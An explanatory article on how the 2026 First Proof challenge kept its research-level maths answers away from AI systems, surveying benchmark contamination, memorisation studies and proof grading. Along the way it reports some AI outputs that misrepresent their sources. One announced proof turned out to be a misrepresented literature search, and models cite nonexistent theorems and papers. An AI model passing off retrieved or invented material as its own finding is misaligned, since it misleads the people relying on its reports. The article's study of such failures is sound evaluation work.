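# How the First Proof mathematics challenge kept its answers from AI systems

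## What was First Proof, and what does contamination mean?

First Proof is a test of how well AI systems do research mathematics. On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians launched it by posting ten questions that had come up in their own unpublished work, along with their encrypted solutions to all ten. They made the solutions readable on 13 February, and until then anyone could set an AI system to work on the questions.

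The delay guarded against contamination. A test question is contaminated when the AI system had access to its answer, or something close to it, in its training data or through a web search. The system can then reproduce the answer, and a reproduced proof looks much like one the system found itself.

The authors had solved all ten questions, although some press reports called them "unsolved". They therefore knew that each question had an answer of about five pages or less, and they had a correct proof to compare with whatever an AI system produced.

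### The team and its aims

Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that Mohammed Abouzaid (Stanford) and Rachel Ward (University of Texas at Austin) conceived the project, then invited Lauren Williams (Harvard) and Nikhil Srivastava (University of California, Berkeley) to develop it with them. The other seven authors were Andrew Blumberg (Columbia), Martin Hairer (EPFL in Lausanne and Imperial College London), Joe Kileel (Texas at Austin), Tamara Kolda (who runs the consultancy MathSci.ai), Paul Nelson (Aarhus), Daniel Spielman (Yale) and Shmuel Weinberger (Chicago). Hairer won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in 2014. Everyone except Ward supplied one question. The group had no funding for the work, and none of its members worked for or advised an AI company during the project.

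In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) asked a fairly narrow question: how do AI systems do with research questions "on their own, without an expert in the loop", when no mathematician points out the gap in a draft or suggests what to try next? They took it as settled that AI was already useful to mathematicians, who were using it to search the literature, check manuscripts for errors, write code and discuss ideas. In all of those uses, a person reads the output and throws away the bad parts. Nobody had good evidence on how the systems did without that help.

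The evidence was missing partly because of who had been producing the research. Howlett (2026), in *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI*, quotes Spielman's complaint that almost all the papers about people using language models come from employees of the companies that make the models. "It comes across as a bit of an advertisement," Spielman said. A company chooses which problems to try and which attempts to write up, so even if its paper is correct, a reader who sees six successes can't tell how many failures went unreported.

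Abouzaid had a similar worry about the tests themselves. AI companies sometimes invite mathematicians to write test problems, for around $5,000 each. In an interview that The New York Times (2026) ran on 7 February, reprinted in The Star as *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026), Abouzaid said he had turned down one such invitation the previous April because "there should be a broader, independent and public effort".

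The team also feared that talk of AI "solving" mathematics would scare off young people and research funders. Hairer told the same interviewer about a high-school pupil who had written to ask whether mathematics loses some of its magic once a machine is better at it. Abouzaid put the point more neutrally in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, saying that the team wanted to be able to tell young people what the field would look like in a few years, which required finding out what the systems can do.

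Because the team thought the hype about AI was overblown and chose the questions itself, a sceptic could suspect that it picked ones that would make the systems look bad. Blumberg denied this in Columbia News' *Could AI Supplant a Mathematician?* (2026), saying that the group did not see its relationship with AI as adversarial. The team also avoided questions involving pictures, which is better evidence than his denial. Abouzaid pointed out that the systems of the time were notoriously bad at visual reasoning, so a team trying to embarrass them would have included such a question.

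The First Proof team held its planning meeting in early December 2025, at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley, and released the first batch of questions two months later. In the team's own trials, the best public chatbots solved two of the ten. On 14 March 2026 the organisers announced a second batch, for which they would run the tests themselves and have expert referees grade the answers. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reported the results on 10 June. By then a non-profit foundation ran the project and had accepted unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the claim to have taken no money is true only of February. The results of a third batch followed on 14 October, with the best system answering nine out of ten questions correctly (First Proof, 2026). The organisers plan a fourth batch for January 2027.

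### Proofs, lemmas and the part of research under test

Research mathematicians mostly want to know whether a general statement is true, and they settle it with a proof, which is a chain of reasoning that leads from accepted facts to the conclusion without gaps. In school mathematics, students mostly look for an answer, such as a number, that a teacher can quickly mark right or wrong.

Among any 51 different whole numbers between 1 and 100, at least one divides another exactly. There are about 10²⁹ ways to choose the 51 numbers, too many to check, but the proof takes only a few lines. Every whole number is an odd number multiplied by 1, 2, 4, 8 or some higher power of 2. For example, 12 is 3 × 4, 56 is 7 × 8, and 15 is 15 × 1. There are only 50 odd numbers between 1 and 100, so at least two of the 51 chosen numbers must be multiples of the same odd number by powers of 2. The larger of those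 two is the smaller one doubled one or more times, so the smaller divides the larger.

The statement about odd numbers and powers of 2 is a lemma here, a smaller result that a mathematician proves on the way to a larger theorem. Lemmas in real research can take weeks to prove. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* compares them to the small problems a professor might give a talented graduate student. Most of the First Proof questions were lemmas from papers that their authors had not yet released. Lemmas suited the purpose because mathematicians seldom publish them on their own, so a solved lemma can stay in a draft, known to a handful of people, until the whole paper is ready.

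"First Proof" states that proving lemmas is only part of a mathematician's job. Williams divides research into three parts, and the challenge tested only the last. A mathematician first comes up with a big question that might guide the field, then develops a framework that breaks it into smaller, more tractable questions, and finally answers those smaller questions and proves the answers correct.

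Abouzaid and colleagues illustrate what this leaves out with the Poincaré conjecture, a claim about three-dimensional spheres that went unproved for about a century. Grigori Perelman gets the credit for proving it, but his proof was possible only because William Thurston had found a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had invented a way of describing how such objects change over time. A test like First Proof would have begun after Thurston and Hamilton had finished. Williams made the same point to The Washington Post, saying it is a misconception that mathematicians just pull conjectures out of a box and try to prove them.

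The organisers tested only the last stage, though they thought the earlier ones at least as important, because it was the one they could measure. A proof of a definite statement is right or wrong, even if it takes an expert to tell. Nobody has a comparable way to score a new definition or a promising question, and in June the organisers said they still had no concrete proposal for one. The closest thing to data is an anecdote Srivastava told Moskowitz about a colleague who used AI to generate 100 questions over a few months and found that one was really good.

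Starting at the last stage also gives the machine some help that a researcher doesn't get, because somebody has already found the right statement and worked out that it is within reach. The authors' prompts to the chatbots in their own February trials even included the sentence "The question has an answer." A mathematician facing a fresh problem usually has no such assurance, and may spend a year on a statement that is false, or true but out of reach. Success on a First Proof question therefore shows less than success on the same question would have shown before its author solved it.

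The authors declined to call the set a benchmark, which usually means a standard set of test questions with a fixed way of scoring. They thought ten questions were too few, and more would be hard to produce because a typical mathematician might create and answer only a few suitable ones in a year. They also had no formal grading scheme. A true statement can have many correct proofs, so a grader can't just compare a machine's proof with the author's line by line.

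The name reflects the same caution. In baking, the first proof is the stage when the whole batch of dough ferments as one mass, before the baker divides and shapes it into loaves. The ten questions were a similarly early stage. The team hoped that other people would experiment with them, share their results and point out mistakes, including sources of contamination the team had missed, and that a proper benchmark would take shape a few months later.

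### How an answer reaches a model

The systems under test were built on large language models. Kolda, in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, describes such a model as a system of equations with weights learned from training data. The weights are billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers. To set them, developers collect an enormous amount of text, including web pages, books and research papers, and have the model predict each next word in it. After each prediction, they adjust the weights to make the actual next word slightly more probable. After many repetitions, the weights capture grammar, facts and common patterns of argument. They can also capture particular passages closely enough for the model to reproduce them, especially passages that appear in many places. These include standard proofs, which mathematicians copy from textbooks into lecture notes and web forums.

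A model's training cutoff is the last date from which its developers gathered text. A model with a January cutoff can't have been trained on a proof that first appeared in March. A tester who knows the cutoff can therefore rule out the training data as a source by using only material that first appeared after that date.

The cutoff doesn't stop a system from finding answers through live search. Many AI systems can search the web while they work on a question and use what they find in their answer. A system with a year-old cutoff can find a proof that somebody posted yesterday. A question is clean only if its answer is missing from both the training text and everything the system can look up.

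Most questions fail that condition. The reporter Joseph Howlett said in Scientific American's *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?* (2026) that almost any mathematics problem someone might think to ask a language model has probably come up before, and that the answer is probably somewhere on the internet.

Suppose a professor gives the problem of the 51 numbers to two AI systems. The first has never had access to the problem in any form, and it finds a proof by writing each number as an odd number times a power of 2. The second was trained on lecture notes that contain the proof, and it repeats that proof in different words. The professor receives two correct proofs of about the same length and gives both full marks, although only the first system has shown any sign that it could solve a problem whose solution nobody has written up.

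A hypothetical example shows how much contamination weakens a correct answer as evidence of ability. Suppose the professor thinks there is a 50% chance that a given system can find proofs of this difficulty for itself, and that a system with this ability gets the problem right 90% of the time. If the proof is online, a system without the ability might still get it right 80% of the time by copying. A correct answer should then raise the professor's confidence only from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. If the system has no access to the proof, and a system without the ability would get it right only 2% of the time, the same correct answer should raise the professor's confidence to about 98%.

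Contamination mainly weakens correct answers as evidence of a system's ability. Wrong answers are still informative, because a system that fails even with access to the proof has shown a real weakness.

Asking the system where it got its proof doesn't help much either. Kolda calls it a "killer" problem that AI models can't reliably give sources for what they produce. Companies can be misled too. Howlett reports that one of the proofs announced by the start-up Axiom Math turned out to be a misrepresented result of a literature search.

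Contamination is harder to judge when the exact answer isn't in print but something close to it is. Kolda found that AI systems could often solve a problem whose solution existed under different terminology or in pieces across several sources, and that they seemed more likely to succeed when the general approach was common in the literature. Calling all of this contamination would be too strict, since mathematicians also read, borrow and adapt earlier work. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who was not on the team, told Scientific American that "Nothing in math is totally without precedent." A system that finds an old theorem and adapts it to a new purpose has done something useful, even if it isn't what the test was meant to detect.

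First Proof let AI systems search the web freely, since a working mathematician would, but tried to make sure that the solutions themselves weren't there. This guards against copying a solution, but not against adapting the proof of a similar published result. Blumberg told Columbia News that the two problems the chatbots solved were the ones close to something already in the literature.

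## How do olympiad and textbook problems leak into AI tests?

When Abouzaid and colleagues announced First Proof, they noted that most mathematics benchmarks used contest questions. Contest and textbook problems are convenient because someone has already written, checked and solved them. For the same reasons, many are available with their solutions on the web, where AI developers collect training text.

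### Where the problems come from

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. In a typical problem, James sends a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the solver must work out how many pages he writes in a year (624). MATH, from the same year, contains problems from past American high-school contests, with worked solutions. Researchers often use a 500-problem sample of it called MATH-500.

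The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong high-school students. Its organisers write two new 15-question papers each year. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the best-known contest for school pupils, the participating countries propose problems and the leaders of the national teams choose six.

Benchmarks leak because their makers publish them for others to use. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies GitHub, a code-sharing site, as one place where people store benchmark problems next to the official solutions. Contest problems leak because students want to practise on them. Contestants usually compare solutions on forums within hours of an exam, and sites such as Art of Problem Solving keep the old problems for next year's entrants.

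Even a new contest problem can have an answer online, because somebody may have asked nearly the same question before. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) used an AI search tool to check the 30 AIME questions from 2025 and found earlier, similar versions of eight online. Most of the eight were among the easier questions, so the team thought the overlap made little difference to the overall scores.

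The first question of the 2025 AIME is one of the eight. It asks for the sum of all bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7, and someone on the question-and-answer site Quora had already asked in which bases the first divides the second. Since 9b + 7 equals 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56. It must also be larger than 16 because b is above 9, which leaves 28 and 56. So b is 21 or 49, and the answer is 70.

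Developers try to keep test questions out of training data, often by deleting text that shares long runs of words with a known test. That filter would probably miss the Quora page, because the page writes the question in different notation. The filter also couldn't have caught the page before February 2025, because there was not yet an AIME question to compare it with.

### Writing a twin of GSM8K

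Researchers can find out how much leakage inflates a score by writing a second test of the same difficulty, keeping it off the web and checking whether models do worse on it. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They showed each writer three GSM8K problems that took the required number of steps, then had the writers create new problems without AI. Other people solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,205 survived this check, a further audit and a final cut to match the size of GSM8K's answers, and these became the test called GSM1k.

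If the new problems were harder, scores would fall without any leakage, so the team put a lot of effort into comparing their difficulty with GSM8K's. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 new ones, which suggests the new problems were, if anything, slightly easier. Two older models trained before GSM8K existed scored about the same on both sets.

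Some models still did worse on the new problems, by up to 8%. The Phi and Mistral families showed a gap at almost every model size, while the leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or none. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the stronger models could solve grade-school problems whether or not they had trained on them. They point out that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and that a company would be unlikely to clean the training data of just one model. Models with a gap could still do more than recite answers. Phi-2 lost 6% but solved more than half of the new problems.

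GSM1k shows less clearly why a score is inflated. A model tends to assign a higher probability to text it was trained on, so the team compared the probability each model gave to GSM8K's text with the gap between its GSM8K and GSM1k scores. The two were only loosely related (a rank correlation of 0.36). One of the models with the largest gaps gave GSM8K's text a fairly low probability, and the Llemma models showed hardly any gap even though their published training data contained a few GSM8K problems. Some developers may have raised their scores without any test answer reaching the model, either by training on problems written to resemble GSM8K or by keeping whichever version of a model scored highest on it.

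By June 2024 the top models were scoring above 95% on GSM8K, so these results are now mostly of historical interest. The way Zhang and colleagues handled GSM1k is more relevant today. They kept it private but committed to publishing it by June 2025, or sooner if open models mastered it, and encouraged other test makers to do something similar. They also kept some problems in reserve, because testing a company's model meant sending that company the questions.

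### Giving a model part of the question

Wu and colleagues looked for memorised problems more directly. They studied Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, because other researchers had reported that reinforcement learning raised Qwen's scores on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes the kinds of answers that earn a reward more probable. The result was strange because random rewards contain no information about which answers are right.

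The team cut each test question short and had a model continue the text. One MATH-500 question asks for how many whole numbers n above 1 the number 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Given only the opening words, up to "n > 1 is", which don't include 2²⁴, a Qwen model produced the rest of the question word for word and then the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, continued with a different question about divisors.

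When researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the remaining 40% exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. The corresponding figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set released after the Qwen model, Qwen completed none of the problems exactly.

Wu and colleagues also found a contrast between two years of the AIME. The percentages below are the shares of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered correctly, according to how much of each problem they gave the model.

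| Test | Whole problem | First 60% | First 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 41.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench | 7.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

On the 2024 AIME, the model got four of the 30 problems right no matter how much of the text it was given. On the 2025 exam, written after the model's release, it got five right when given the full text and none when given 60% of it. The most plausible explanation for the unchanged 2024 score is that the model had memorized problems from that exam.

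Wu and colleagues then generated random arithmetic problems that couldn't have been in the training data. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement on these problems. They explain the earlier puzzle by arguing that the training method tends to strengthen outputs that are already very probable, which on MATH-500 were often memorised correct answers.

A high completion rate is strong evidence that questions were in the training text, but a low rate is much weaker evidence that they weren't. When the researchers used chat format for the same prompts containing the first 60% of each question, the model's share of right answers fell from 53.6% to 20.2%, although its training data hadn't changed. The prompts also have to leave out enough of each question. Given the first 80% of each 2025 AIME question, the model completed 16.7% of them exactly without having trained on them, probably because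 many AIME questions end in stock phrases.

The method also doesn't measure what the model would have scored without the leak, since it might have solved some of the memorised problems anyway. The team tested only small open models, mostly from the Qwen family, so the percentages aren't estimates for large commercial systems.

### Comparing old contests with new ones

Contests are an easier source of fresh problems, since their organisers write new ones every year. Balunovic and colleagues built MathArena, a public site that tests AI models on contest problems, typically within hours or days of the contest. Training a model on new data takes much longer, so the tested models are very unlikely to have trained on the answers. Their paper covers more than 50 models and 162 problems from 2025.

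Researchers looked for leakage by comparing each model's score on the 2025 AIME with its score on the 2024 exam, which had been online for much longer. One exam might have been easier than the other, so they used human contestants' results to adjust for difficulty. If the score that put a student in the top tenth was higher in 2024, a model at that level should also have scored higher on the 2024 exam.

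Many models beat this expected 2024 score, often by 10 to 20 percentage points, and QwQ-32B-Preview beat it by about 40. The researchers found a much smaller gap for the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), a less prominent contest whose problems are less likely to be in training data.

I would put more weight on the overall pattern than on any single model's excess.

Each year's AIME has only 30 questions, so even with four attempts at each, a middling score has a margin of error of about nine points either way. Luck could explain most of a ten-point excess for one model, but not why so many models' scores deviated in the same direction. The adjustment also assumes that whatever made one exam harder for students made it harder for models to the same degree.

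Like GSM1k, the comparison can't identify the cause of the gap. A developer who used the 2024 AIME to choose between versions of a model would produce the same kind of gap. Balunovic and colleagues also count that as contamination, though it can happen without any answers reaching the model.

### Scoring an integer or grading a proof

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. *USA* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, explains that this format suits AI testing because a program can mark the answers by checking for an exact match. This costs almost nothing, even for thousands of answers, and leaves little room for dispute. It also limits which problems a test can include. When MathArena turned the February 2026 HMMT into a benchmark, it left out the problems that required a proof or a construction.

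A blind guess at an AIME answer has about a one in a thousand chance of being right, but a correct answer can still come without a valid argument. In the question about bases, a program could try every base from 10 to 1,000, find that only 21 and 49 work, and add them to get 70. That earns full marks, although the program has not ruled out bases above 1,000. A proof has to rule them out, which takes one line here because when b is above 49, b + 7 is larger than 56 and so can't divide it.

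A model can also reach the right integer through faulty reasoning. When Wu and colleagues gave Llama3.1-8B only 40% of the text of one 2025 AIME problem, it answered correctly, but they found its reasoning faulty.

Judges who grade full proofs catch much of this. In MathArena's tests, Grok 4 averaged 90.4% on four short-answer contests but scored only 5 out of 42 on the 2025 IMO, where human judges graded full proofs. Many of its initial IMO responses were little more than a final answer. GPT-5 averaged 91.3% on the short-answer contests and scored 16 out of 42 on the IMO. Some of the drop is because olympiad problems are harder. But the judges also caught faults that an answer-checking program would have missed, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro citing theorems that don't exist.

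Grading of this kind is slow. Contests don't usually publish their marking schemes, so MathArena's judges had to write their own, and two of them graded each anonymised proof independently. An AI model would grade faster but can miss errors that people catch. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models that scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. Two separate AI evaluations had credited its proofs of Problems 3 and 6, but the official graders gave those proofs one point each.

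Proof grading doesn't solve the problem of leakage, though, since a copied proof still earns full marks.

### What a fresh olympiad paper measures

The IMO comes close to combining new problems with graded proofs. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that in 2026 technology companies received the problems only after the human contestants took the exam, and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. No model could have trained on solutions to those problems, although an older problem might still resemble a new one.

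AI systems have improved quickly at the IMO. In 2024, Google's system took two to three days to solve four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. In 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved the first five problems and missed the sixth, scoring 35 out of 42, exactly the gold-medal threshold (*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*). Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argued that the result should not have been a great surprise, because some models already available to the public had done decently on the same exam.

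In July 2026, systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, got full marks at the maths Olympiad, as did only seven of the 666 human contestants. Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, adds that Xiaohongshu's model, dots-note-3.0, was the lightest in its family. The investor Deedy Das also gave the questions to four other leading models, and all four scored 42, which is full marks. His informal run is weaker evidence about contamination than the official entries, because human solutions may already have been online by then.

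An olympiad can no longer rank AI systems once they all get perfect scores on it. Balunovic and colleagues warned that short-answer contests might reach this point as early as 2026. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper on MathArena, lists some harder tests, including a Hungarian contest for university students and a selection of especially difficult problems from 2025.

Even in harder contests such as the IMO, contestants have limited time. They get two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each, so the organisers need problems that a very good teenager can solve in an hour or two using techniques taught before university. Somebody has already found a neat solution to each problem before the contest. The difficulty is mostly in spotting which known techniques apply and how to combine them.

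Decades of past papers and worked solutions show those techniques, so even a new olympiad problem belongs to one of the best-documented kinds of mathematics. Abouzaid and colleagues call contest questions "an artificial domain" because they don't reflect how researchers work.

A lemma in a research paper is shaped by the needs of a larger theorem, not chosen to be solvable in an afternoon. Understanding it may require definitions that only a few specialists use, and there may be no stock of similar problems to practise on. The First Proof questions still resembled olympiad problems in one way, because the team knew that they had fairly short solutions. Even so, about seven months after the gold-level olympiad results of 2025, the best public chatbots solved only two of the ten questions in the team's own trials. Those chatbots were not the systems that had taken the olympiad, so the comparison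 is rough, but it suggests that a gold-level olympiad score was a poor guide to how AI would do on research lemmas.

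## How were the ten questions made and chosen?

The First Proof team, Abouzaid and colleagues, looked through its own unfinished work for problems that nobody had written as a test. A question qualified if it had come up in a mathematician's own research, that mathematician had since proved the answer, and the answer had not appeared on the internet, in talks or in any other public forum.

Each proof had to fit on about five pages. Abouzaid explained in The Star that AI companies cap the length of a single response because quality drops beyond a certain point, so the team avoided questions that needed a longer answer. This ruled out most of the results mathematicians are proudest of. The team thought the main theorems of its own papers were too hard for the systems anyway, and mostly used lemmas from those papers instead.

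Finding suitable lemmas took a lot of work because an author had to search a long argument for a step that mattered to the whole, had a short proof and made sense to someone who hadn't seen the rest.

### Where the ten questions came from

Abouzaid and colleagues list nine fields for the ten questions. Nine of the questions match these fields fairly clearly, but Question 4, an inequality about the roots of polynomials, is harder to place.

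| No. | Author | Field | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hairer | Stochastic analysis (random functions) | Simplified version of a result from a forthcoming paper with Jacopo Peroni |
| 2 | Nelson | Representation theory (symmetries written as matrices) | Less precise form of a lemma from forthcoming work with Subhajit Jana |
| 3 | Williams | Algebraic combinatorics (counting with algebra) | Joint work with Houcine Ben Dali, since released as a preprint |
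| 4 | Srivastava | Roots of polynomials | Conjecture of D. Shlyakhtenko; proof with Jorge Garza Vargas and Zack Stier |
| 5 | Blumberg | Algebraic topology (shapes studied through algebra) | Excerpt from a paper with Michael Hill and Tyler Lawson |
| 6 | Spielman | Spectral graph theory (networks studied through matrices) | Lemma that Spielman left out of a 2015 paper |
| 7 | Weinberger | Lattices in Lie groups (discrete patterns inside continuous symmetries) | Extension of a theorem by Fowler, with Sylvain Cappell and M. Yan |
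| 8 | Abouzaid | Symplectic geometry (the geometry behind classical mechanics) | Short motivating discussion in a research paper |
| 9 | Kileel | Tensor analysis (arrays of numbers with several dimensions) | Joint work with D. Miao and G. Lerman |
| 10 | Kolda | Numerical linear algebra (solving large systems of equations by computer) | Joint work with Johannes Brust |

Seven of the ten solutions have co-authors from outside the team, eleven people in all. Keeping the answers private therefore depended on them too.

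Eight of the questions ask whether something is true, without hinting at the answer. The answer is no for Questions 1 and 7 and yes for the other six. Random guessing would get any one of these right half the time, so the proof matters much more than the yes or no. The remaining two questions are more open. Question 5 asks for a definition, a theorem and its proof, and Question 10 asks for an efficient method of calculation and an analysis of how much computation it takes.

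### Trying out the candidates

Over a few weeks, the team tried roughly 20 candidate questions on Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Pro, and on GPT-5.2 Pro once OpenAI had released it. Abouzaid and colleagues published four criteria for the final selection:

1. The AI system had not revealed an earlier answer that the authors didn't know about.
2. A one-page statement was enough for the systems to "understand" the question, meaning that they could restate it in their own words before starting to answer.
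3. The question's authors agreed to release a human proof of the right length at the right time.
4. No member of the team contributed more than one question.

Difficulty isn't on the list. The team says it tested more than ten questions to find the boundary between what the models could and couldn't solve, which leaves open whether it then favoured questions they couldn't solve. It didn't remove every question the models could solve, because the chatbots later solved two of the final ten.

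About half the candidates were dropped, but Abouzaid and colleagues don't say how many were dropped for each reason. Contamination may not account for all of them. If ten people had brought two candidates each, the limit of one question per person would by itself have removed ten of the 20.

Asking the systems to restate a question was a sensible precaution, because they sometimes answered a different one. Williams says in the Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule* (2026) that a system would replace her question with one that the existing literature could answer. Such a failure might mean that the mathematics was too hard or that the question was badly worded.

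In early tests, the AI inconsistently ignored key information in Kolda's problem, so she rewrote the statement with more explicit instructions "to try to give the AI a better chance". The published version of Question 10 runs to several paragraphs, defines nearly every symbol and specifies which kind of computation to avoid.

An author also had to rule out answers that would technically satisfy a question but show nothing new. Question 3 asks for a Markov chain, a process that jumps at random from one state to another, whose long-run behaviour follows a particular formula. A standard recipe, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, can produce such a chain for any formula by using the formula to set the chances of each jump. Williams therefore asked for a "nontrivial" chain and specified that its rules must not use the polynomials in the formula.

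### Using the models to search for earlier answers

Mathematicians checking whether a lemma is new normally search for it in the terms of their own field, so they can miss a paper from another field that proves the same thing in different language. AI systems are good at translating between fields. This is one reason contamination is hard to rule out, but it also makes them useful for detecting contamination. Blumberg mentioned in Columbia News that his colleague Mehtaab Sawhney had described how a language model helped him solve a problem by finding a similar one in another subfield.

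The first criterion relied on this ability. An author gave a candidate question to a model and rejected the question if the response led to an existing answer. False alarms were a nuisance but not a serious problem, because an author can check a claimed source in a few minutes. Williams, for example, has had a system attribute an answer to a paper of hers that did not exist.

Misses are more serious because an author may have no way to notice them. The model might not find the earlier paper, or it might use the paper's argument without citing it.

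Suppose, for illustration, that one candidate in ten has an answer online that its author doesn't know about. Without screening, the chance that a set of ten contains at least one such question is about 65%. If the models catch 70% of these questions, about 3% of the remaining candidates still have an answer online, and the chance that a set of ten contains at least one falls to about 28%. The real search missed relevant online material for some of the questions, which the organisers found through their final tests in February.

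The criterion also applied only to earlier answers to the same question, so it didn't exclude a question similar to a published result whose proof someone could adapt. Blumberg knew his question was close to something in the literature and chose it partly for that reason. He described it as a natural generalisation of a known result, "but not a trivial generalization", which he thought would make it a good test of what AI can and can't do.

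### What Google and OpenAI received

Searching for leaks in this way created a small one, because the team had to send unpublished questions to two of the companies whose systems people were most likely to test on them. The companies received the questions but not the authors' solutions.

The team turned off the setting that lets the companies use chats to train and improve their models. Google still kept the chats for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. In a footnote, Abouzaid and colleagues say they read the companies' terms as allowing two exceptions. OpenAI can keep a chat longer after removing the details that connect it to a user, and Google may keep a chat for up to three years if a human reviewer has looked at it.

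Under the ordinary limits, a question sent to both companies on 20 January would have left Google's servers by 23 January. It would have stayed on OpenAI's until 19 February, six days after the team released the solutions.

This probably did little harm. Training on the text of a question alone wouldn't help a model much in proving the answer. The chats also contained the models' own attempts, some of which may have been correct or nearly so, but a model that can already produce a correct proof doesn't need to train on one from a chat log.

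More worryingly, somebody at one of the companies could have noticed the questions and started work early, which would have given that company weeks instead of the eight days between the launch and the release of the solutions. There is no evidence that anyone did, but the team couldn't have checked and had to rely on the companies to follow their own terms.

In the preliminary tests, the team asked each question one-shot and didn't reply to the answer. A mathematician who replies that the third step is wrong, or that a different approach looks more promising, reveals part of what they know about the solution. Because the team sent no such replies, the companies' records contained no hints from people who had already solved the problem.

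For the second batch, Abouzaid and colleagues had contributors try their questions under zero data retention, so that the provider kept no copy.

### Question 6, a lemma about networks

Spielman's question is only four sentences long. It concerns graphs, which are networks of points (vertices) with edges connecting some pairs. Roughly, the question is how large a group of vertices someone can choose from any graph while keeping the connections inside the group weak compared with those in the whole graph.

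In the question, the graph's Laplacian measures these connections. It is a square matrix L with one row and one column for each vertex. Each diagonal entry is the number of edges at that vertex. Every other entry is −1 if an edge connects the vertices of its row and column, and 0 otherwise. For a triangle, the rows are (2, −1, −1), (−1, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, 2).

If each vertex has a number and x is the list of those numbers, the Laplacian L gives a total, xᵀLx, which is the sum over all edges of the squared difference between the numbers at the edge's two ends. On a triangle with the numbers 1, 0 and 0, two edges contribute 1 each and the third contributes 0, so the total is 2.

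For a set S of vertices, let L_S be the Laplacian of the graph that keeps every vertex but only the edges with both ends in S. For a number ε between 0 and 1, S is ε-light if the matrix εL − L_S is positive semidefinite. This means that for any numbers assigned to the vertices, the total over the edges inside S is at most ε times the total over all edges. A set with no edges inside it is always ε-light, because its total is zero.

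The definition is easiest to work out for a complete graph, in which every pair of vertices has an edge. If the graph has n vertices, a set of two or more of them is ε-light exactly when it has at most εn vertices. (A single vertex has no edges inside it, so it is always light.)

Suppose S has k vertices. Write 1 on one of them, −1 on another and 0 on every other vertex of the graph. The edge between the first two contributes 2² = 4. Each of the 2(n − 2) edges from those two vertices to the rest contributes 1, so the total over the whole graph is 4 + 2(n − 2) = 2n. The same calculation inside S gives 2k. If S is ε-light, then 2k is at most ε × 2n, so k is at most εn.

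This choice of numbers shows that larger sets fail, but proving that smaller sets always pass requires an argument that covers every choice. Any numbers on the vertices can be shifted by the same amount to sum to zero without changing the differences between them. In a complete graph, the squared differences over all edges add up to n times the sum of the squared numbers, minus the square of their sum. After the shift, the second term is zero, leaving n times the sum of the squares. Inside S, the same formula gives at most k times the sum of the squares. If k is at most εn, the total inside S is therefore at most ε times the total for the graph, as the definition requires.

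With n = 100 and ε = 0.2, the largest light sets have 20 vertices. When S has 20 vertices, the numbers 1 and −1 give a total of 40 inside S and 200 in the whole graph, and 40 is exactly 0.2 × 200. When S has 21, the total inside S is 42, which exceeds the limit of 40.

Spielman asked whether there is a fixed number c above 0 such that, for every ε between 0 and 1, every graph with n vertices has an ε-light set of at least cεn vertices. Complete graphs have large light sets, but they are very regular. The same c must also work for graphs made of dense clusters with a few edges between them, and for graphs with one hub and thousands of spokes.

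It is fairly easy to show that c can't be more than 1/2. Suppose a graph has two vertices and one edge, and ε is 0.99. The set of both vertices isn't light, since it contains the graph's only edge, so the largest light set has one vertex. Since εn is 1.98, c can be at most 1/1.98. This bound approaches 1/2 as ε approaches 1.

Proving that some c always works is much harder. Spielman's proof shows that c = 1/42 works. For a graph with 10,000 vertices and ε = 0.2, it guarantees a light set of at least 48 vertices. A complete graph of that size has light sets of 2,000 vertices, so the guarantee is weak in that case, but the question asked only for some constant.

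Spielman's proof builds the set one vertex at a time, starting from a single vertex. At each step, Spielman tracks how close the set is to breaking the lightness condition and how strongly its edges tie it to the rest of the graph. Spielman proves that at least half of the remaining vertices are safe to add with respect to lightness, and that more than half are safe with respect to the outside ties. These two groups must overlap, so there is always a vertex that is safe on both counts.

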